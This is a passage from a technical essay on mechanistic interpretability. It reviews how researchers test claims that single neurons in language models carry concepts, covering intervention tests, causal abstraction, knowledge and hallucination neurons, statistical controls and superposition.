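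The average can also hide what the neuron responds to. An average effect of 53% could come from about half of the effect on every pair of statements, or from nearly all of it on half of the pairs and almost none on the rest. In the second case, the neuron may carry something narrower than truth, such as whether a statement about geography is correct. To justify saying that it carries the concept of truth, we need to know when it is active on other texts and whether later layers use its activation in the same way each time.

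### Two tests of a description

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed two tests for claims such as "this neuron represents years". The observational test requires the neuron to fire (have a positive activation) on every input the description covers and on no others. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", we could try "2001" and "2002", which it covers, and "pizza" and "$5.75", which it doesn't. Precision is the share of covered inputs that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of activating inputs that the description covers.

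The intervention test checks whether the model uses the concept. It needs a task that the model solves perfectly and whose answer depends on the concept. One example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes with Y + 1. We run the prompt with 2023, but give the neuron the activation it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a form that affects this task. The claim that the neuron carries the year is fully correct only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs.

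Three invented neurons show how the tests differ:

| Neuron | When it fires | Answer for 2023 with the activation from 2000 | Answer for 2023 with the activation from 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year detector | On every year, equally strongly | 2024 | 2024 |
| Detector of 2000 | Only on 2000 | 2001 | 2024 |
| Year carrier | On every year, with a different strength for each | 2001 | 1988 |

The detector of 2000 could have an indirect effect as large as the total effect when we compare 2000 with 2023, so someone who tested only that pair might conclude that it carries the year. The year detector passes the observational test perfectly, but swapping its activation between two years changes nothing, because the activation is the same for both. To see any effect, we would have to take the activation from a prompt without a year, such as "The year after college is". Only the year carrier passes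 both tests.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues applied the tests to descriptions that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. GPT-4 had written these for about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each description's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 (0.6%) that scored at least 0.8.

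Even these descriptions had an average precision of only 64% and a recall of 50%. Within the sample, higher scores didn't go with better results (the correlation was −0.1). The scoring method helps explain this. Each score came from only ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

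One neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes" was just as active on words like "drastic" and "enormous". Another, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and missed days that didn't follow "on". In most cases, the unexpected inputs were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Recall may have been low partly because any activation above zero, however weak, counted as firing.

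Vague wording also makes some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which doesn't make clear whether pasta should count.

For the intervention test, the team grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped their activations between 256 pairs of prompts for each task, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. In most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random, with numbers as the exception. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The information was therefore in a subset of the neurons, but the descriptions were a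 poor way to find them.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, and they doubt that neurons are the best unit of analysis. However, they count a swap as a success only if the model gives the new answer. Suppose the original answer leads by 2 logits, and a complete change would put the new answer ahead by 2. Swapping a neuron that carries 40% of this change reduces the original answer's lead to 0.4, so the swap counts as a failure.

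The two prompts in each pair also contained different examples of the same concept, such as two countries. A neuron that detects locations without distinguishing between them would fail for the same reason as the year detector, even if "locations" describes it perfectly. So the results are stronger evidence against single neurons in GPT-2 XL carrying particular values, such as which country a text mentions, than against their detecting categories. They also come from a 2019 model and one early method for describing neurons.

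### Descriptions that depend on the texts

People make similar mistakes when they describe a unit by the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections of text for the sentences with the highest values of "neuron 221" in BERT's final layer, which is a coordinate of the layer's output, not an MLP neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone suggests a clear but different description of the unit.

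The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets whose sentences scored highest on a coordinate, 82% of the sets whose sentences scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. The collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each yields a different group of similar sentences. Some patterns extended beyond local clusters. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a coordinate in 23% to 30% of the cases the team checked, but this happened in both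 the novels and the Wikipedia passages in only 7.4% of cases.

It isn't surprising that random directions did as well as the coordinates, because the axes of a layer's output have little special status. MLP neurons might do better, but the team's advice to check a description on several datasets applies to them too, because a list of top examples leaves out weaker activations and any kind of text the researcher didn't search.

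### Matching a neuron to a variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The algorithm, called the high-level model, is a small causal graph whose variables people can understand. An alignment matches each variable to a unit or group of units in the network, and each activation of those units to a value of the variable. The algorithm is a correct description if intervening on the units always has the same effect on the output as intervening on the variable they match.

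Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second pair does, and then compares the two. Suppose we think that a certain neuron carries the first variable. We can test this on the following input:

- **Original input:** triangle and triangle, then triangle and square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
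- **Neuron's activation from an input that starts with square and pentagon:** that first pair doesn't match, so the answer should change to "true".
- **Neuron's activation from an input that starts with pentagon and pentagon:** that first pair matches, so the answer should stay "false", although the shapes are different.

The third case is as important as the second because, if the neuron responded to triangles, swapping in its activation from the pentagons might change the answer when it shouldn't.

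*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. It depends on which pairs of inputs the researchers choose. Suppose they are testing whether a neuron carries grammatical number, and half of their texts are singular and half plural. In half of random pairs, both texts have the same number, so the swap shouldn't change the verb. A neuron with no effect would therefore score 50% if the model always chooses the right verb without a swap.

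Mediation is a special case in which we ignore every part of the network except the input X, the neuron Z and the output Y. If X affects Y only through Z, the neuron mediates the whole effect, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. In this graph, Z is only the neuron's activation, and nothing matches an activation of 6 to "plural" or to any other concept. Even complete mediation therefore doesn't show which concept, if any, the neuron carries.

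Causal abstraction requires more than an indirect effect. If a neuron carries grammatical number, swapping its activation between "keys" and either "key" or "cabinet" should change the verb, while swapping it between "keys" and "cabinets" should not. Each activation must also have only one meaning. If an activation of 6 meant "plural" in some sentences and "singular" in others, no alignment of this neuron with grammatical number could be correct. An indirect effect for one pair of texts tests only the first swap, and even a partial change counts.

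Ablation doesn't show that a neuron carries a concept, because the added variable in the high-level model of an ablation only indicates whether the researcher has removed something. Geiger and colleagues point out that such studies can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

The theory also helps with labels that are too narrow. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson made it peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have had the same effect. Likewise, if a neuron responds to all plural nouns, an experiment that contrasts only "keys" with "key" might lead us to call it a neuron for keys. Swaps between other nouns would show that this label is too narrow.

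### A neuron for each Sudoku cell

Some neurons in a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles come close to this standard. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a sequence of placements such as "row 3, column 5 is 9". The model completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. They studied what it does when only one digit can still go in a cell, which Sudoku players call a naked single.

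For every cell, they searched the last MLP for neurons that were much more active when the cell had exactly one possible digit than otherwise. They found 91 such neurons, one each for 71 of the 81 cells and two each for the other ten.

They then took 1,000 boards that each had two naked singles. On each board, they set the one or two neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their average activation. The logit of the correct digit fell by 11.4 on average, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66, so the ablation didn't simply damage the model's ability to solve naked singles. These averages combine cells that have one neuron with cells that have two. If the model filled all cells equally often in this test, about 88% of the ablations involved a single neuron.

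The neuron makes the model fill this cell next, and the earlier layers determine the digit. The neuron's output weights raise the scores of all nine digits in its cell almost equally. Before the last MLP, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of cases. Removing the neuron therefore doesn't show that it stores the correct digit, even though that digit's score drops so much.

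Whether the neuron is a mediator therefore depends on which boards we compare. If we change the cell's only possible digit from 7 to 4, the neuron should fire equally strongly on both boards and carry almost none of the change in the answer. If we change the board so that the cell has two possible digits, the neuron should switch off and carry much of the change.

Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated an average boost of 3.0 logits from the output weights, far less than the 11.4 they found by ablation. The two figures are probably compatible, because the calculation appears to give the boost per unit of activation, in which case an activation of nearly 4 would account for the difference.

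The case is favourable partly because the rules of Sudoku determine exactly which digits are possible in a cell, so nobody has to decide whether a board is "related to" naked singles. The ablation shows that the model cannot commit to a cell without the neuron. A full interchange test would also switch the neuron on for a cell with two possible digits, which should make the model fill that cell too early.

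### Knowledge neurons

Claims that neurons carry facts have been harder to defend. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few MLP neurons in BERT express each fact. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, like "The capital of Ireland is __", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin". To exclude neurons that responded to the wording, they kept only those that scored highly on most paraphrases of the same fact.

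This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the threshold was adjusted for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average was between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. On sentences from the web, the neurons were much more active when the text contained both Ireland and a blank in place of Dublin than when it mentioned only Ireland.

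Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore respond more to a relation like "capital of" than to a particular fact. Also, a 29% reduction in an answer's probability often leaves the answer unchanged. If "Dublin" has a probability of 60%, it falls to about 43%, which may still be the highest.

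*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. BERT had to choose between words like "this" and "these" before a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both".

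Despite this apparent success for the method, Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together rather than grammatical or factual knowledge. Ablating the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which isn't plural and fits phrases like "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural nouns.

These objections concern different claims. The 5.2% is evidence against exclusivity, because the rest of the network could usually predict the right word without these neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons lack content. The effect on "scattered" does bear on content, since it suggests that "likely before a plural noun" describes the plural neuron better than "grammatically plural" does.

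Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a 2022 method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a sentence began with "Ottawa", the model still called it the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. This is good evidence that the edit changed an association between particular words and not a belief in the ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence about mediation, because a unit can carry the association from "Canada" to "Ottawa" even if other units handle the reverse.

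Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. They studied layers rather than single neurons. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. This method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how far the answer recovers.

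"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could edit the fact there, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely at nearly every layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but the pattern was the same with other editing methods and measures.

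A possible reason is that an edit only needs to add a signal strong enough to override the old answer and doesn't need to remove that answer from wherever the model stores it. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where information passes in an ordinary run, even if an edit elsewhere works just as well. This makes editing a poor way to confirm that a unit carried a fact.

Researchers have continued to look for knowledge neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images and scores neurons on whether suppressing them removes the target fact and leaves others intact. Both criteria are necessary, since ablating a neuron that does nothing would also leave the other facts intact. Work on how newer models recall facts continued in 2026.

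### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output vectors of the knowledge neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, and never did when they edited random neurons. This shows that the knowledge neurons are active on the right prompts, but not what those neurons contributed before the edit, because the edit supplied the new answer.

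A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output vector determines what effect it has. The architecture doesn't require the two to refer to the same concept, so "a neuron for X" can mean that X makes it fire or that it promotes X. The label "an" for neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large describes its output. For the Sudoku neurons, the label "only one possible digit" describes the input, while the output boosts all nine digits. A neuron that fires on the word "France" could promote "Paris", suppress "Germany" or pass on the information that the text mentions a country.

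Lists of top sentences and the observational test support labels about a neuron's input, while pushing the neuron or multiplying its output vector by the vocabulary embeddings supports labels about its output. Neither kind of evidence establishes mediation by itself. Huang and colleagues note that two neurons with the same description, such as "numerical values", may have different functions. One in an early layer might detect a number, and one in a middle layer might compare two numbers.

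The output vector can be misleading in early layers because its match with the vocabulary shows only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. An early neuron may act mainly by activating later neurons or changing the input to an attention head, and we need an intervention to find out.

A neuron's activation also limits the information it can pass to later layers. The GPT-2 XL neuron that supposedly represented minor changes had similar activations on "minor" and "major". When a neuron's activations on two words are equal, it adds the same vector to the residual stream for both, so later layers can't use it to distinguish them. The neuron might still help later layers detect that the text describes the size of something.

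Gated neurons, like those in Llama 3, are even harder to label because their activations can be strongly negative as well as positive. The same neuron could therefore promote a word in one context and suppress it in another. A rule that counts only positive activations as firing would miss one of these effects. Labels for these neurons need to include which inputs produce each sign, as well as what the output vector promotes.

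## Chance findings, selection and controls

Models with 8 billion parameters typically have more than 400,000 MLP neurons. If we measure every neuron's effect and report the largest, that effect can look impressive even if no neuron does anything unusual.

Suppose we patch 400,000 neurons one at a time and average each neuron's effect on the logit difference over 100 pairs of prompts. The null hypothesis is that every neuron's true average effect is zero, so the measured effects come only from our choice of prompts. Suppose also that these errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.02 logits. The largest of n such errors is usually close to the value z that a single error exceeds with probability 1/n:

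P(Z > z) = 1/400,000, so z ≈ 4.6 standard errors

The largest error averages slightly higher, about 4.7 standard errors, or 0.094 logits. A test of that neuron alone would give a p-value of about one in a million. About 20,000 neurons would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Chance on this scale matters mainly for small effects. If the total effect is 4 logits, 0.094 logits is about 2% of it, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 53% found for neuron 11065 in Llama 3 8B. However, real errors may not fit the assumptions. Neurons that respond to the same prompts have similar errors, which lowers the expected maximum, while a few prompts with extreme effects can raise it a lot.

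Using more prompts shrinks the errors but solves only part of the problem. Suppose we use so many that the errors vanish, and the neurons' real effects are small and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits. The largest effect is again about 0.094 logits. It is now real and will appear on new prompts, but it still lies at the end of a smooth distribution. Almost every neuron affects the output a little, so a more useful null hypothesis is that a neuron has no more effect than others like it.

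### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights.

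In the simplest example, a randomised version of BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random layers pass on information about which words a sentence contains.

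The team then compared probes on the real BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. On film reviews, the real model's probes beat random guessing at every layer, but did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. In the last experiment, the team predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. Its word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, and only this improvement is evidence that the layers have learned something.

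To calculate a p-value, the team runs the same analysis on the real network and on B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. When searching for neurons, we can compare the best neuron's score in the network under study with the best neuron's score in each random network. This accounts for the search, so we need no further correction for the number of neurons. Testing every neuron separately and correcting for 400,000 tests would take about 8 million random networks.

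A fully random network is a weak control for mediation claims. For example, GPT-2 Small with random weights hardly responded when "man" replaced "nurse", so many neurons in the trained model would have larger effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests less drastic alternatives, such as randomising a single block, rotating the activations or using a partly trained version of the model.

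More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered and how they measured errors, and report their uncertainty. For example, they could report that a neuron reproduces more of the effect of changing a subject from singular to plural than any other single neuron, and give a confidence interval and a list of close competitors. The neuron's indirect effect has one correct value once the intervention is specified, but the mechanism may have no single correct location, because several routes may each be sufficient, as in the OR pair. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

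### What each control rules out

No single control covers every alternative explanation:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layer | Any damage to this layer has the effect | The neuron is simply more active than most |
| Neurons matched for activation size | Any change of this size has the effect | The search found this neuron by luck |
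| Untrained network | The architecture and the input words produce the result | Training had some other effect on the neuron |
| Shuffled labels | The search would succeed with any labels | The neuron tracks something that accompanies the labels |
| Held-out prompts | The neuron matters only on the prompts used to find it | The neuron responds to wording that all the prompts share |
| New templates | The neuron depends on one sentence pattern | The neuron responds to another concept that changes at the same time |
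| Other tasks | The model needs the neuron for everything | The model needs it for some task nobody tried |
| Correction for multiple tests | The result is the largest of many chance results | The effect is real but too small to matter |

Random neurons are often a weak control because many of them are nearly inactive. Suppose the candidate has an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 2, so it adds a vector of length 12 to the residual stream. A random neuron with an activation of 0.1 and an output vector of the same length adds a vector of length 0.2. Setting the candidate to zero then changes the residual stream 60 times as much as setting the random neuron to zero. A fairer control would be a neuron that matches the candidate in both activation and output vector length, so that it adds about as much.

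Shuffling the labels is most useful when the researcher repeats the whole search with the shuffled labels. A linear classifier with access to 350,000 activations can usually separate 2,000 texts perfectly, however we label them, but with shuffled labels it should do no better than chance on new texts. If it does better, information from the test texts has leaked into the search, perhaps because the researcher used all the texts to choose the neurons before setting some aside.

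Held-out prompts also correct the estimate of an effect's size. In the earlier calculation, suppose the true effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 0.028, and the largest will be about 0.13. On new prompts, we should expect the same neuron's effect to be about half that, because we chose the neuron partly for its error.

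The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 400,000 neurons, an effect must then exceed about 5.2 standard errors. But if we use half of the prompts to choose 20 candidates and test only those 20 on the other half, 2.8 standard errors are enough. When a search returns a long list, we can instead estimate what share of it is false. At a threshold of 0.0001, we expect at most about 40 of 400,000 neurons to pass by chance, so we expect at most about 8% of a list of 500 to be false.

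Testing an intervention on other tasks is informative only if the model does them well without it, since intervening on a neuron cannot harm performance that is already at chance. It helps if the other task is nearly identical to the original. The Sudoku experiment, for example, checked a second cell on the same board.

### Are neuron-level circuits necessary and specific?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an experiment that combined several of these controls. It tested five models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, on six tasks, such as two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the team used gradients to score the neurons and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the neurons selected for at least half of the prompts. The team then set every neuron in the circuit to zero on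 200 new prompts.

To measure necessity, they also removed an equally large random set of other neurons:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model gets 90% right normally, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. The actual averages were similar: 0.49 when the team scored neurons with integrated gradients and 0.50 with RelP.

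A test of specificity compared the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. Replacing activations with their means instead of zero raised these figures to 36.1 and 30.7. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the differences were only 0.7 and 5.4 points, so removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own.

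The specificity result is the more convincing of the two. The team did not choose the random neurons by activation size, so some of the measured necessity may come from removing unusually active neurons. The other tasks' circuits are a fairer comparison because they also consist of high-scoring neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when the team removed another task's circuit, compared with 55% to 100% when it removed their own.

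The averages also obscure failures. Removing the neuron circuit for the task with Mary and John did not change accuracy on that task. The team found a similar result in Gemma 2 2B using the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to represent activations with a few active features. Removing the 256 features shared by most of the task's prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's most important features made the correct name far less likely. The team concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary by prompt. A search that keeps only what recurs across prompts can therefore pick out components that represent the template, so testing on new templates is a useful control.

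Even successful circuits typically included only about 4% of the neurons on a prompt's list. For the same task, the two scoring methods produced circuits that shared, on average, only 16% of their combined neurons. These circuits typically contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a circuit being necessary and specific as a whole is not evidence that any particular neuron in it matters.

### An audit of the "hallucination neurons"

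*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a much smaller group, fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, predicts whether the model will hallucinate, meaning give a plausible but false answer. It also reports that these neurons make the model too willing to comply with users.

To find them, they asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. For every neuron, they measured the length of the vector it added during the answer, as a share of the length of the whole MLP output. A classifier then learned to recognise false answers from these numbers. Its training minimised

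prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". In Gemma 3 4B, they made up about 0.01% of all neurons, or roughly 35 of 348,160.

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new questions and compared them with classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia was 76.9% with the H-neurons and 62.0% with random ones, and accuracy on biomedical questions was 71.0% and 56.0%. Results were similar in most of the other models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the H-neurons did worse than random ones on questions about things that don't exist (43.1% against 50.6%). This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry information about false answers, and the results are unlikely to be due to luck in the search.

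A large weight under an L1 penalty is weak evidence that a particular neuron is special, because a similar neuron can end up with no weight at all. Suppose two neurons have identical activations, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an L1 penalty of 2, so small accidents in the data can decide which neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4, 2 and 4, so it is lowest when the two neurons share the weight equally.

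One neuron's prominence seems to come largely from this selection step. Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, describes a personal project that repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and found 38 H-neurons. Neuron 4288 in layer 20 had a weight of 12.17, which was 1.65 times the next largest. *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to the project, reports six tests of whether the classifier depends on it:

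| Test | Result for neuron 4288 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Telling false answers from true ones by itself | AUC of 0.590 | 0.703 for the best single neuron; 0.5 is guessing |
| Gap between its average values for true and false answers | 0.326 standard deviations | Nguyen required 0.5 |
| Changing the strength of the penalty | No weight under strong penalties; falls from first to 5th and then 11th place as the penalty weakens | A stable neuron would keep its place |
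| Share of examples on which it contributes most | 7.4% | Nguyen required 30% |
| Setting it to zero | Accuracy falls by 1.03 percentage points | Nguyen required 2 points |
| Strongest correlation with another neuron | 0.492, with a neuron that has no weight | None |

The most telling result is how the classifier changed with the penalty. Under stronger penalties, it still reached 69.5% accuracy without neuron 4288, and under a weaker one it spread its weight over 219 neurons and reached 80.5%. The loss of 1.03 points is also small. The classifier's accuracy was 76.5% (confidence interval 73.6% to 79.5%), which suggests a test set of about 800 answers, so the loss amounts to about eight answers. The correlation of 0.492 is weaker evidence, because it means the two neurons share only about a quarter of their variation and are far from interchangeable.

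Nguyen did this project alone, on one model, and chose the thresholds. The tests also appear to concern the classifier rather than Gemma itself. They make it unlikely that neuron 4288 is the key to detecting false answers, but a neuron that detects them poorly can still affect what the model writes.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 and measured the effect on behaviour. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. This tests whether the neurons influence behaviour, but not whether they transmit the effect of an earlier cause.

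*Week 2*, a progress report from Nguyen's project, reports the same scaling with random neurons as a control. On 1,000 questions with misleading context, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance from 64.2% to 70.5%, or about 2.09 percentage points per unit. Eight random sets averaged 0.02 points per unit, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16. By the formula for random networks, eight sets can't give a p-value below 1/9, but the gap is too large for luck to be a credible explanation. A comparison with three random sets showed a similar contrast on questions with false premises.

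Activation size could still be part of the explanation. The search used the size of each neuron's contribution, and unless the researchers put all neurons on the same scale first, an L1 penalty favours those with large values. The H-neurons may therefore add much more to the residual stream than random neurons do. Nguyen also found that 36 of the 38 neurons, when measured over whole responses, tracked response length more closely than truth. As of the progress report, Nguyen had not checked whether the scaling damaged the model's other abilities.

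Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. The classifiers again worked well on trivia and biomedical questions. Setting Gemma's nine trivia H-neurons to zero lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. They report that this fall is statistically significant, but their test compared the ablated model with the normal one. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a fall more than half as large. In MedGemma, removing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Differences of about a point are therefore weak evidence that the H-neurons have a specific effect.

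The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, since one might expect accuracy to rise without the neurons if they caused false answers. The model may have refused more often, as Gao and colleagues' theory of compliance would predict, and the team counted refusals as wrong. The ablation may also have done general damage.

Cavus and colleagues then tested how stable the selection was by repeating the search on random resamples of the data and comparing the resulting sets of neurons in pairs. On average, two sets shared 45% to 69% of their combined neurons, depending on the type of question. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons. They also found that 19 of 22 H-neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron outside the set. This correlation result needs a control, because a randomly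 chosen neuron might often have such a match too, given almost 350,000 possible partners.

The search on trivia questions selected ten neurons and the search on biomedical questions selected eight, with four in common. If both searches had picked neurons at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.0002 neurons. But a search that tends to pick highly active neurons could select the same ones twice for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Repeating both searches with shuffled labels would show how often this happens. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the neurons that the biomedical search selected in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues consider it the strongest candidate for further work, but they have not ablated it on its own.

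## The objection from distributed representations

A neuron could pass all of these controls and still be the wrong unit to describe. The objection goes like this:

1. A neural network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a pattern of values across many neurons.
2. These directions need not line up with single neurons.
3. A test on one neuron therefore measures a slice of several features.
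4. So a claim that names one neuron and one concept misdescribes the mechanism.

The idea is older than language models. In 1981, Geoffrey Hinton's theoretical work suggested that a network's representations need not align with individual neurons. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, also credit the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who wrote in 1986 that "patterns", or weighted combinations of units, carry concepts. Many researchers still began with single neurons, following the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they then found that neurons in both artificial and biological networks respond to several kinds of feature. Elhage and colleagues gave the objection its modern form in 2022 with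 *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### Two concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts. Concept C lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so raising C by 1 raises neuron 1 by 0.6 and neuron 2 by 0.8. Concept D lies along (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. Later layers read each concept by taking a dot product with its direction:

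readout of C = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

readout of D = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

Now we change the input so that C rises from 0 to 1 while D stays at 0. Then we run the original input again and give one or both neurons their new activations:

| Neurons swapped | Change in the readout of C | Change in the readout of D |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron is a mediator because it responds to the input contrast and its response affects the readout of C. The two indirect effects add up to the total effect. But swapping neuron 1 alone changes D more than it changes C, although the input contrast did not change D. A researcher who measured only C would miss this. In an ordinary run, the two neurons' effects on D cancel out, so only swapping both together changes C without changing D.

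Neuron 1's activation is also ambiguous. It is 0.6 both when C is 1 and D is 0 and when C is 0 and D is 0.75. Causal abstraction requires each activation to have one meaning, so neuron 1 can't be the variable for C.

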